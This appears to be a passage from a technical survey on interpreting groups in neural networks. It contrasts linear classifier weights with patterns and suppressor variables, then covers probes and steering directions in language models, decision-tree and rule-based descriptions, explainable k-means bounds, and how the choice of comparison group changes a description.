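Suppose A and C are the same size and words occur independently within each group. The weights are then 0 for "film", 2.77 for "great" and −3.35 for "bad". Adding "great" to a review multiplies the odds that it belongs to A by e^2.77, or 16, and adding "bad" divides them by about 28. A review that contains "great" but not "bad" has about a 90% probability of belonging to A. These figures apply only to the comparison with C.

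"Great" has the largest difference in averages, but "bad" has the largest weight. Only 5% of the reviews in A contain "bad", so the word almost rules out membership in A. "Great" is weaker evidence because 20% of the negative reviews also contain it. Weights and differences in averages can rank words differently even when the words are independent.

The fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise

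loss = average of −(*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)) + *λ*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …)

Here *y* is 1 for a member and 0 for a comparison input, and *p* is the model's probability that the input is a member. The first part is large when the model gives the correct group a low probability. The second part, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by *λ*, which the analyst sets. With 6,000 words and a few hundred reviews, some combination of words will usually separate the groups perfectly. Without a penalty, the loss would then keep falling as the weights grew, so no set of weights would minimize it. The L1 penalty prevents this and also sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a list short enough to read.

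The size of a weight also depends on the unit of its feature. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove that without a penalty, multiplying a feature by some factor divides its weight by the same factor. For example, the weight for a review's length is a thousand times larger if the analyst measures length in thousands of words instead of words. Analysts therefore usually put all features on a common scale before comparing weights.

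### A large weight on a feature that does not differ

Even when the features are on a common scale, a feature's weight doesn't show how the group differs from the comparison group on that feature. Suppose an inspector receives two features of each review, the amount of praise and the length. On average, reviews in the group contain more praise than the comparison reviews but are equally long. In both groups, longer reviews contain more praise because they contain more of everything. In suitable units, with praise listed first, the difference in averages is *δ* = (1, 0), and the covariance matrix Σ within each group has the rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1).

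If the features follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance in both groups, the log-odds are exactly a weighted sum of the features. The best weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference in averages. The inverse has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 5), so

*w* = Σ⁻¹*δ* = (4, −4)

Length gets as large a weight as praise, although average length is the same in both groups. A reader who took the weights as a description would wrongly conclude that the group's reviews are short.

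The classifier is right to give length a negative weight. Its score is four times the difference between praise and length, so it measures how much praise a review contains for its length. Subtracting length from praise reduces the variance within each group from 1.25 to 0.25 and leaves the difference between the group means at 1. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random member of the group above a random comparison input, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is about 0.74 with praise alone, 0.5 with length alone and about 0.92 with both.

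Statisticians call a feature like length a suppressor variable. It does not differ between the groups, but it gets a weight because it cancels noise in another feature. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, trace the idea to Paul Horst's 1941 work on educational research.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts each patient's reading for age, which gives age a nonzero weight. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between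 the sexes. A clinician who sees that the model uses sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

The same ambiguity matters when someone checks a hiring model for discrimination. A weight on sex may mean that the model uses sex as a sign of how well a person will work. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, it may also mean that the model is removing a sex-related difference from another feature, which makes its output less dependent on sex. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the features relate to each other, as well as the weight.

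A suppressor's weight can have either sign and can exceed the weight of the informative feature. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording. Only the first channel differs between two conditions, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, with the same sign. The correlation between the score and the condition is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second alone and 0.92 for the combination.

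A feature that is more common in the group can even get a negative weight. Tu and colleagues simulated 1,000 men, of whom 318 had high blood pressure. About 58% of these men had an above-average birth weight, compared with 48% of the others, so a logistic regression that used only birth weight would give high birth weight a positive weight. But men who are heavy at birth also tend to be heavy as adults. Among men who now weigh up to 90 kg, high blood pressure was slightly less common in those with a high birth weight (19.9% against 23.1%), and the same was true of heavier men (55.0% against 56.9%). Once the model includes current weight, high birth weight gets a negative weight. Both signs are correct, but the negative one compares men of similar current weight, so it doesn't show that high birth weight is more common among men with high blood pressure.

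### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between the weights, which show how to extract a signal from the features, and the pattern, which shows how strongly each feature reflects the signal. They also show how to get from one to the other. Write each feature, measured from its average, as a multiple of the classifier's score plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score:

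*x*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ*s* + remainder

Taking the covariance of both sides with *s* removes the remainder and leaves Cov(*x*ⱼ, *s*) = *a*ⱼ Var(*s*). The score is itself a weighted sum of the features, so its covariances with all of them are Σ*w*. The pattern is therefore

*a* = Σ*w* / Var(*s*)

Var(*s*) is a single number, so it affects the size of the pattern but not the proportions between features. For praise and length, Σ*w* is (1.25 × 4 − 1 × 4, 1 × 4 − 1 × 4) = (1, 0), so the pattern correctly shows a difference in praise and none in length. Here Σ is the covariance within the groups. If the groups are equally large, the covariance over all inputs gives (2, 0), which is the same pattern up to scale.

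In this example, multiplying by Σ undoes the earlier multiplication by Σ⁻¹, which leaves the original difference in averages. Pahde and colleagues prove that fitting each feature directly to the group label gives the same difference. An analyst who only wants the pattern can often skip the classifier and subtract the averages. The classifier's accuracy on new inputs is still a useful check on whether the groups differ enough for the pattern to be worth interpreting. If the classifier is imperfect, perhaps because of a strong penalty, its pattern may not match the difference in averages, because it shows how the features vary with the classifier's score rather than with the true label.

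Haufe and colleagues tested weights and patterns on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from a grid of 64 channels. The signal appeared in two corners of the grid. A much stronger distractor, unrelated to the signal, appeared in one of those corners and in a third corner. The weights of a logistic regression without a penalty had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65, and an L2 penalty, which discourages large squared weights, raised it to 0.76. The patterns computed from the same three classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, as did the covariance of each channel with the label.

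All three sets of weights were large in the corner that contained only the distractor, and consistent enough there across datasets that a significance test would have confirmed them. Repeating an analysis on new data therefore does not reveal a suppressor, because the suppressor improves the prediction every time.

Patterns have a different weakness because they include every feature that correlates with the difference. If a group contains many reviews of Steven Spielberg's films, "Steven", "Spielberg" and "shark" may all score highly, and the pattern does not show which would still matter if the others were known.

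Both methods miss some differences. If "funny" and "sad" always appear together in one group and never together in the other, as in the two cases described earlier, the groups' averages are identical, so the pattern is zero. The best weights are also zero, because a weighted sum of separate words cannot represent "both or neither".

### Short lists and near-duplicates

The L1 penalty shortens the list of words, but when several words carry the same information, which of them stays on the list can be arbitrary. Suppose "Steven" and "Spielberg" appear in exactly the same reviews, and their weights should add up to 2. Giving each word a weight of 1 produces the same predictions as giving one word all of it, and the L1 penalty is 2*λ either way. In real data the two words are only near-duplicates, and a handful of reviews that contain just one of them can determine which word gets the weight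 and which drops out. Another sample of reviews may reverse the result.

An L2 penalty would divide the weight evenly, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². Both names would stay on the list, but each would look half as important as it would alone. Neither penalty gives a good list of the differences between the groups. The pattern does better. If the two names have the same variance and are perfectly correlated, multiplying the weights (2, 0) by the covariance gives both names the same value.

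A word's absence from an L1 list is therefore weak evidence that the groups use it equally often. Refitting the model on random subsets of the reviews helps reveal near-duplicate words, which tend to replace one another in the list from one subset to the next.

The features in an L1 list also depend on *λ*. If *λ* is very high, every weight is zero. As *λ* decreases, the first feature to get a nonzero weight is the one with the largest difference in averages, because changing its weight reduces the loss fastest. With equally large groups, the initial rate of reduction is a quarter of the feature's difference in averages, or 0.15 for "great" and about 0.14 for "bad". Just below *λ* = 0.15, the list for A against C therefore contains only "great", although "bad" has the larger weight without a penalty.

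In the example of praise and length, praise likewise enters first. Length gets no weight until praise has one, because until then there is no noise for it to cancel. A very short list therefore closely matches the top of the pattern, while a longer one may include suppressors. Analysts usually choose the *λ* that gives the best predictions on new data, which favours keeping suppressors because they improve predictions.

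Haufe and colleagues therefore reject the idea that sparse weights, most of which are zero, are easier to interpret. A classifier with few non-zero weights may be detecting something present in many features, and one with many non-zero weights may be detecting something present in a single feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* concedes that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate.

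### When to report weights and when patterns

The pattern shows how members of a group differ from other inputs, and it can be reported in units that readers understand, such as "80% of these reviews contain 'great', against 20% of the negative ones". Weights are better for deciding whether a new input belongs to the group, or for showing how much a feature adds once the others are known. Reported weights should have the words "with the other features held fixed" next to them, because readers will otherwise take a negative weight to mean that the feature is low in the group.

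It often helps to report both a feature's weight and the difference between its averages in the two groups. A feature with a large weight but almost no difference in averages is probably a suppressor. A large difference with a weight near zero suggests that other features already carry the same information.

*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* (Angrick, Ottenhoff and colleagues, 2021) describes a device that turns brain activity into sound. Forty linear classifiers applied their weights to signals from electrodes in one participant's brain to produce the sound. To find out which brain areas the device relied on, the researchers converted the weights with the method of Haufe and colleagues, and found that frontal areas contributed most. Interpreting the weights directly could have led them to the wrong areas. Haufe and colleagues illustrate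 this danger with a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut.

### Concept directions in image networks

The features can also be a network's own activations. The weights then form a direction in activation space, as does the difference in averages. A concept activation vector is a direction that leads from inputs without a concept to inputs with it, and researchers usually take it from the weights of a linear classifier. In networks where they knew what the concept was, Pahde and colleagues compared such directions with patterns.

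They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age class of another collection. They then ran the same image through the network with and without the change and took the difference in activations as the true direction. Patterns were closer to the true direction than weights were in every layer of the main network they tested, but weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The first result is not surprising, because the true direction is a difference between activations with and without the concept, and the pattern is computed in nearly the same way.

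A second experiment is more convincing because it measures what the networks do. Networks trained on the altered images learn to use the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues retrained them with a penalty for reacting to the concept direction, which should remove the shortcut if the direction is right. They then added the timestamp or the extra brightness to every test image. The table shows each network's accuracy on these images. The weights column gives the range across four kinds of linear classifier, including logistic regression.

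| Network | Images | Before correction | Corrected with weights | Corrected with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | skin | 0.28 | 0.30–0.37 | 0.69 |
| VGG-16 | X-rays | 0.50 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | skin | 0.54 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | X-rays | 0.48 | 0.67–0.74 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | skin | 0.55 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | X-rays | 0.46 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.61 |

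The pattern did best in five of the six cases. In the sixth, other useful signals in the X-rays may have been correlated with brightness, so that removing the whole pattern removed them too. The pattern also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by up to eight percentage points. Accuracy hardly depended on the method for adhesive bandages, a shortcut that occurs naturally in the skin photographs. The evidence for patterns is therefore strongest for shortcuts that the researchers planted themselves.

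### Mean differences and trained classifiers in language models

Language model researchers similarly use directions in a model's activations for two separate tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering the model by adding a direction to its activations while it writes. A linear classifier trained on activations is called a probe.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared mean differences with probes on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. Each direction came from 144 examples, half of which contained the concept. The two methods detected concepts about equally well, with an average AUC of 0.942 for mean differences and 0.940 for probes. In steering, a language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for how well they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Mean differences scored 0.239 and probes 0.098. Asking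 for the concept in the prompt scored much higher, at 0.894.

The detection scores should be interpreted with some caution. A logistic regression trained only on word counts, without the model's activations, reached 0.914. A language model wrote the examples, and Wu and colleagues note that the regression exploits statistical quirks of such text. Typical words may therefore account for much of a direction's score of 0.94 on these texts.

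Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a series of directions running from one adjusted for covariance, like Σ⁻¹*δ*, to the plain mean difference *δ*. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in each of three models, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that detected the concept best.

The example of praise and length suggests a reason. Adding the pattern (1, 0) to a comparison review's features moves them towards those of a typical member. Adding the weights (4, −4) also makes the review shorter, although members are not shorter. The result is a combination of features rare in both groups. If something similar happens inside a language model, adding the weights would push its activations into states it rarely reaches in normal use.

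The two directions can differ greatly in practice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The pattern typically had a similarity of 0.99 with the mean difference, but only 0.30 with the weights in one model and 0.23 in the other. The weights were also less stable. When the researchers trained each probe five times on overlapping parts of the data, the two least similar sets of weights typically had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the patterns and the mean differences.

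Greater stability may also help with detection when new texts differ from the training texts. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained logistic regression and mean-difference directions on textbook-style medical questions and also tested them on other styles. Their average AUCs were almost the same, at 0.721 and 0.724 respectively. But on one unfamiliar style, mean differences did better in all four models, by 0.07 on average. A suppressor could produce such a gap, since it helps only as long as the noise it cancels keeps the same form, but the comparison doesn't show that this was the cause.

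Researchers often compute the mean difference from pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the subtraction then cancels whatever they share. The formula is the same for unpaired texts, so the benefit comes entirely from choosing comparison texts that otherwise match the group.

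Even with pairs, the result is an average, and it may resemble few of the individual differences if they point in many directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and also when the two sets of activations were clearly separated along the line between their averages.

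## Describing a group by rules: decision trees

A decision tree describes a group with a few yes-or-no questions instead of a weighted sum. YASENN forms its groups by fitting regression trees to activations. An inspector tree is fitted after the groups are formed, and it predicts an input's group from features that people can read, such as the words in a review.

The usual fitting procedure is CART, short for "classification and regression trees". It starts with all the inputs in one node and tries every question that could split them. A yes-or-no feature allows only one question. For a numerical feature, CART sorts the inputs by value and tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values, so *n* different values give *n* − 1 candidates. It keeps the best split across all features, then repeats the search in each of the two new nodes. It stops when a node contains only one group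 or when the tree reaches a size limit set by the analyst.

The best split is usually the one that leaves the lowest Gini impurity. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the groups' shares of a node, then

impurity = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + …

The Gini impurity of a node is the chance that two inputs drawn at random from it, with replacement, belong to different groups. It is 0 if the node contains one group and 0.5 if it contains two groups in equal numbers. The impurity of a split is the average impurity of its two nodes, weighted by the number of inputs in each.

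In the review example, suppose a tree has to separate group A from the negative reviews in group C, with equal numbers of each. The impurity is 0.5 before the first split.

| Question | Answer | Share of all reviews | Share of these in A | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "great"? | yes | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.320 |
| Contains "great"? | no | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.320 |
| Contains "bad"? | yes | 0.325 | 0.08 | 0.142 |
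| Contains "bad"? | no | 0.675 | 0.70 | 0.417 |

Splitting on "great" leaves an impurity of 0.320, and splitting on "bad" leaves 0.325 × 0.142 + 0.675 × 0.417 = 0.328, so the tree splits on "great" first.

If words occur independently within each group, "bad" is still useful as a second question. Among reviews that contain "great", 90% of those without "bad" belong to A, compared with 25% of those with it. Most reviews without "great" belong to C whether or not they contain "bad", so asking about "bad" would not change the prediction for them.

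Each path from the first question to a leaf is a rule whose conditions are joined by "and". The rule for A's leaf is "contains 'great' and does not contain 'bad'". It fits 76% of the reviews in A, but about one in ten of the reviews it fits belongs to C. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2025) proves that a tree's paths are sufficient reasons for membership only if the tree faithfully represents the grouping. The rule for A is therefore good evidence that a review belongs to A, but not a sufficient reason.

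### Why the tree and the regression disagree

A logistic regression on the same data gives "bad" the larger weight, because the word almost rules out membership in A. The weight doesn't depend on how many reviews contain the word, but Gini impurity does. Only about a third of the reviews contain "bad", and splitting on it leaves the other two thirds in a 70–30 mixture.

For two equally large groups, the reduction in impurity has a simple formula. If a word appears in a share *p* of one group and *q* of the other, and *m* is the average of the two shares, then

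reduction = (*p* − *q*)² / (8*m*(1 − *m*))

The reduction is 0.180 for "great" and 0.172 for "bad". The numerator is the squared difference in averages, so a tree's first question tends to be about the word with the largest difference. The denominator is smaller for words that are rare or nearly universal, which increases their reduction and almost makes up for the smaller difference in "bad".

When the margin between splits is this small, the choice of impurity measure can also change which one comes first. ID3, another common tree algorithm, uses entropy, which measures a group's uncertainty in bits. Splitting on "great" leaves 0.722 bits and splitting on "bad" leaves 0.719, so ID3 would start with "bad". A feature's place in the first question is therefore weak evidence that it is the most important one, unless the next-best split is much worse.

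### What a path leaves out

A path contains only the conditions that helped to separate the groups. "Film" appears in 90% of the reviews in A but never in the tree, because it is just as common in C and splitting on it leaves the impurity at 0.5. A path is therefore a discriminant description, like the one-condition rule for hard drives, and not a profile of the group. It can omit even a word that every review in A contains.

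A tree also leaves out some features that distinguish the group, since it drops near-duplicates much as an L1 penalty does. Once the tree has split on "Steven", splitting on "Spielberg" would barely reduce impurity, because nearly all the reviews on one side contain "Spielberg" and almost none on the other side do. An analyst can recover near-duplicates by listing the next-best splits at each node and the impurity each would have left.

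Trees can express some differences that a weighted sum cannot. In the earlier case where "funny" and "sad" always appear together in one group and never together in the other, a tree can separate the groups perfectly with two questions. However, CART may miss this tree, because it selects each question by how much that question alone reduces the impurity, and neither word reduces it on its own.

### One tree for all groups or one tree per group

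An analyst with several groups can fit one tree that predicts which group an input belongs to, or a separate tree for each group against the rest. The two approaches can describe the same group differently. Suppose groups A, B and C of the reviews are equally large. A single tree for all three splits first on "bad" because the word separates C from both other groups. This split leaves an impurity of 0.541, compared with 0.573 for "great". A tree for A against B and C pooled splits first on "great", which leaves an impurity of 0.323, compared with 0.403 for "bad". "Bad" is less useful here because it is as rare in B as in A.

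In a single tree, the comparison group also changes along the path. The first question separates A and B from most of C. The next question applies only to the reviews without "bad", so it mainly contrasts A with B. With separate trees, each group's first question is the best one for that group, but the rules can overlap, and some inputs may fit none of them. A single tree puts every input in exactly one leaf, but a small tree may not have a separate leaf for every group.

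The visualisation tool VINE (Britton, 2019) describes each group with the smallest possible decision tree, which has a single question. For each record, VINE varies one feature, keeps the others fixed and plots the model's predictions as a curve. It then clusters records with similarly shaped curves, so each group contains inputs to which the model responds in a similar way. The tree separates each cluster from all the other records. In one example, a model predicted hourly bicycle rentals, and VINE varied the hour of day. For most records, the curve peaked at the morning and evening rush hours. One cluster had a much flatter curve, and VINE labelled it as non-working days.

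Several clusters often received nearly the same label, so VINE merges two clusters if their questions use the same feature, point in the same direction and have thresholds that differ by no more than 5% of the feature's range. This makes the display easier to read, but it also changes the groups to suit their descriptions.

Britton found that the labels were far more accurate for the real clusters than for random ones, so a one-question tree does not fit just any group. Britton also checked the labels against the H-statistic, which measures how much the effect of one feature depends on another. Across three datasets, 60.5% to 65.7% of the labels used one of the three features that interacted most strongly with the plotted one, compared with 23% to 30% expected by chance. The remaining labels may reflect interactions that are strong only in a narrow range, as Britton suggests, or features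 that stand in for the ones the model used.

### Rules with stated coverage and error

Cluster-Explorer (Ofek, 2024, *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*) searches for rules directly instead of reading them from a tree. For each rule, it reports the share of the cluster's members that fit the rule (coverage) and the share of the inputs fitting the rule that belong to other clusters (separation error). In a dataset of adults' incomes, one cluster's rule was an age between 16 and 35 and an education level between 4 and 13, with a coverage of 92% and a separation error of 4%. Another cluster's rule was an age above 35, an education level below 5 and a relationship status other than unmarried, with a coverage of 96% and a separation error of 1%.

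Cluster-Explorer first divides each numerical feature into ranges in several ways and adds negative conditions such as "not unmarried". It then runs an algorithm for finding items that often occur together, which returns combinations of up to five conditions that at least 80% of the cluster's members meet. This step uses only the cluster, so it is self-descriptive. The next step is contrastive and removes rules with an error above 30%. Finally, Cluster-Explorer drops any rule that another rule beats when coverage, error and length are all considered.

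With these limits, group A would get two separate rules when compared with C. "Contains 'great'" has 80% coverage and 20% error, and "does not contain 'bad'" has 95% coverage and just under 30% error. The tree's rule, which combines the two, has 10% error but is excluded because its coverage is 76%. "Contains 'film'" is excluded because half of the reviews it fits are in C. Adding "film" to another rule would lengthen it without reducing its error, so these rules also leave out features that the groups share.

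Ofek tested Cluster-Explorer on 98 clusterings of public datasets. Each rule's score was the average of its coverage, one minus its error, and one divided by its number of conditions. Cluster-Explorer scored 0.84, a method that extracts rules from a random forest scored 0.72, and an ordinary decision tree scored 0.58. The tree's rules had an average error of 0.61, so most of the inputs that fit a rule came from other clusters.

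This comparison is somewhat unfair to the tree. The score consists of the three quantities that Cluster-Explorer optimises, and the tree could have at most five questions on a path, which limits it to 32 leaves. In another test with 70 simulated clusters, the tree scored below 0.05, but more than half of the clusters could not have had their own leaf. Cluster-Explorer's score fell to 0.59 in that test.

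Twelve people with data analysis experience also rated the explanations from 1 to 7. Cluster-Explorer averaged 5.92, the forest's rules 3.71, the tree's rules 3.42, and the member nearest the cluster's average 1.7. The participants saw each rule's coverage and error, so they may have been rating those figures as much as the rules. The low rating for the member nearest the average still suggests that one typical row of a table is hard to interpret, though a typical image can be informative.

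### Explainable k-means: one leaf per group

Other research examines how much worse a clustering gets when a small tree has to define it. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) requires a tree with exactly *k* leaves for *k* clusters, so that each cluster has a single rule with at most *k* − 1 conditions. As a result, the tree puts some inputs in a different cluster than k-means did.

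Their algorithm, iterative mistake minimisation (IMM), starts from the centres k-means finds. At each node, it considers the thresholds that leave at least one centre on each side and picks the one with the fewest mistakes. A mistake is an input separated from its own centre. IMM sets these inputs aside and repeats on both sides until every leaf contains one centre. In an illustration with five clusters, the four splits made 1, 2, 12 and 0 mistakes.

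Dasgupta and colleagues use the clustering's cost to measure how much a tree worsens it. For k-means, the cost is the sum of the squared distances from the inputs to the centres of their clusters. For k-medians, it is the sum of the unsquared distances, where each distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. The price of explainability is the largest factor by which the best tree with *k* leaves can raise the cost above that of the best unrestricted clustering. With two clusters, the best single threshold at most doubles the k-medians cost and at most quadruples the k-means cost. The table shows how the bounds for larger *k* have improved. The sign ~ means "up to a constant factor", and ln *k* is accurate for large *k*.

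| Known by | k-medians, at least | k-medians, at most | k-means, at least | k-means, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ~log *k* | ~*k* | ~log *k* | ~*k*² |
| 2023 | ln *k* | 1 + *H*ₖ₋₁ | ~*k* | ~*k* ln ln *k* |

Here *H*ₖ₋₁ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1), which grows roughly like the logarithm of *k*. For ten clusters, the 2020 theorem limits IMM's increase in the k-medians cost to a factor of 19, while the newer bound is about 3.8.

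*The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) gives the newer upper bounds. For k-medians, a simple algorithm achieves the bound on average. It repeatedly picks a random threshold from those that separate at least two centres still in the same node.

An example shows where the sum comes from. Suppose an input is a small distance *d* from its own centre and a large distance *D* from each of the other *k* − 1 centres, and every centre differs from the input in a different feature. Each cut separates one centre from the input, and the chance of separating a given centre is proportional to its distance from the input. The probability that the input loses its own centre is therefore about *d* / ((*k* − 1)*D*) at the first cut, *d* / ((*k* − 2)*D*) at the second, and *d* / *D* at the last. These probabilities add up to *H*ₖ₋₁ × *d* / *D*. An input that loses its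 own centre is assigned to one about *D* away, so the expected extra distance is *d* × *H*ₖ₋₁, on top of the original *d*. Gupta and colleagues prove that no arrangement of centres is worse for this algorithm.

The algorithm's guarantee holds only on average over its random choices. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system of AI agents, Algorithmist, which proved that an algorithm without random choices can reach the same bound when the number of clusters or features is fixed. For k-means, Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound in the table is the correct one.

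These bounds describe worst cases. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) reports that the price of explainability is close to 1 on several real datasets. The bounds also concern distances, so they don't guarantee that a tree's rules fit most members of each group. They don't apply to groups without meaningful centres, which a network's activity may well produce.

### How CART breaks up groups

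Dasgupta and colleagues show that labelling the inputs with their k-means clusters and fitting an ordinary tree to the labels, an obvious alternative to IMM, can split a cluster unnecessarily. In their example, two clusters of 500 points each sit side by side, and a third cluster has two points far above them, one over each large cluster. A horizontal cut would separate the small cluster without any mistakes, but it leaves a Gini impurity of 0.499 because the large clusters stay together. A vertical cut leaves only 0.004, so CART makes that cut and splits the small cluster in two.

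The resulting three-leaf tree puts 1,001 of the 1,002 points in the correct cluster, but its rule for the small cluster fits only one of that cluster's two members. The other member shares a leaf with 500 other points and can be arbitrarily far from them, so the clustering cost has no upper limit.

Argov and Wagner (2025), in *SpEx*, trace the problem to the Gini criterion, which rewards a split for separating inputs from different groups but does not penalise it for separating members of the same group. Their method links every pair of inputs in the same group and looks for thresholds that cut few of these links relative to the number on each side. They compared it with CART and EMN, a later refinement of IMM, using trees with as many leaves as clusters. The table shows how well each tree reproduced the k-means clusters it had to describe, measured by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1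 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

| Dataset | Inputs | Features | EMN | SpEx | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 150 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Dry beans | 13,611 | 16 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 512 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 512 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Newsgroup posts | 11,314 | 768 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

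Argov and Wagner conclude that CART does well on small datasets and badly on large ones. The number and kind of features may matter more than the number of inputs, since CART nearly matched the other methods on more than 13,000 beans. The beans have 16 measured features, whereas the digits, photographs and posts each have hundreds of numbers computed by another neural network. No method did well on those three datasets. A threshold on one of those numbers would mean little to a reader, so these trees would explain the groups poorly even if they were accurate.

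### Tree size, accuracy and stability

Larger trees usually reproduce the groups better but are harder to read. For A against C, a tree with one question classifies 80% of the reviews correctly, and a tree with two classifies 84%. Adding the condition about "bad" halves the error of group A's rule but lowers its coverage from 80% to 76%.

Some groupings have no short description. Suppose nine groups of reviews each contain a word that no other group contains, and a tenth group contains none of the nine words. Identifying the tenth group requires ruling out all nine words, so its path has nine conditions. Dasgupta and colleagues use the same construction to show that a tree for *k* clusters may need a path with *k* − 1 conditions.

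*ExKMC* (2020) allows more than one leaf per cluster. It starts with the IMM tree and adds leaves until the tree reaches a size the analyst chooses. According to *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024), extra leaves have improved both practical results and the proved bounds. The drawback is that a cluster may then need several rules joined by "or".

Trees can also be shallower if a question has more than two answers, such as several ranges of a measurement. Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Clustering via Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees*, list every possible path through the features and choose the set of paths that gives the most compact clusters. On measurements of wheat kernels from three varieties, one question with three answers reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.61 against the true varieties. Running k-means and then CART reached 0.50 with four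 clusters and up to three questions per path. On outlines of four kinds of vehicle, both methods did poorly, at 0.11 and 0.07, so a short tree may still divide the inputs in the wrong places. The method also forms its own clusters, so if the groups came from a network, it would replace the groups that the analyst wanted to explain.

A tree is especially sensitive to small changes in the data when two questions are almost equally good. If an analyst drew 100 random reviews from each of groups A and C, "bad" would beat "great" as the first question in roughly four samples out of ten. With 1,000 reviews from each group, this would still happen in about three samples out of ten.

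How much this matters depends on the size of the tree. With only one question, the rule for A would change from "contains 'great'" to "does not contain 'bad'". With two questions, both trees give A the same rule, with the conditions in a different order. With thousands of words to choose from, the later questions could change too. As with an L1 list, it helps to refit the tree on random subsets of the inputs and count how often each condition appears in a group's rule, whatever its position.

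When a tree has to leave the groups unchanged, the inputs that don't fit can be listed as exceptions for the analyst to examine one by one. In *How to Find a Good Explanation for Clustering?*, Bandyapadhyay, Fomin and colleagues look for the smallest set of inputs to remove so that a tree with one leaf per cluster reproduces the remaining groups exactly. In their example with five clusters, removing nine points was enough. They give an efficient test of whether a tree can fit without any removals and, for *k* clusters, an efficient algorithm that removes at most *k* − 1 times as many inputs as necessary.

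## How the comparison group changes the description

Most of the worked examples so far compared group A of the film reviews with the negative reviews in group C. The table below keeps group A and varies the comparison group. As before, words occur independently within each group, and the groups are equally large. When A is compared with a single group, a word's logistic regression weight then equals its log odds ratio, which is the log-odds that a review in A contains the word minus the log-odds that a review in the comparison group does.

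| Comparison group | "film" | "great" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 2.23 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2.77 | −3.35 |
| B and C pooled | 0 | 2.49 | −2.21 |
| A, B and C together | 0 | 1.65 | −1.75 |

When A is compared with B, "great" is the only useful word. "Bad" ranks first when A is compared with C, and "great" ranks first when B and C are pooled. Adding A's own reviews to the pool makes "bad" rank first again, even though it adds no new kind of review. A's reviews raise the share of comparison reviews containing "great" from 25% to 43% and lower the share containing "bad" from 32.5% to 23%. Both changes weaken the contrast with A, but the change in "great" weakens it more.

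The last two rows treat each word separately. Words that are independent within B and within C are not independent in the pool, because a review without "bad" probably comes from B, where "great" is more common. A regression on both words, with equal numbers of reviews from A and the pool of B and C, gives weights of about 2.41 and −2.06, which leaves the order of the words unchanged.

### The question behind each comparison

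None of the rows is wrong, because each answers a different question about group A. The next table lists the usual options.

| Comparison group | Question | Example for group A |
|---|---|---|
| All other inputs | What separates the group from everything else in the data? | B and C pooled |
| The whole population | How does the group differ from the data in general? | A, B and C together |
| The nearest group | What separates it from the group it most resembles? | B |
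| Inputs with the same predicted class | What is particular to the group, beyond its class? | B |
| Inputs with the opposite outcome | What goes with this outcome rather than the other? | C |
| A matched sample | What still differs when certain features are equal? | negative reviews of the same films |

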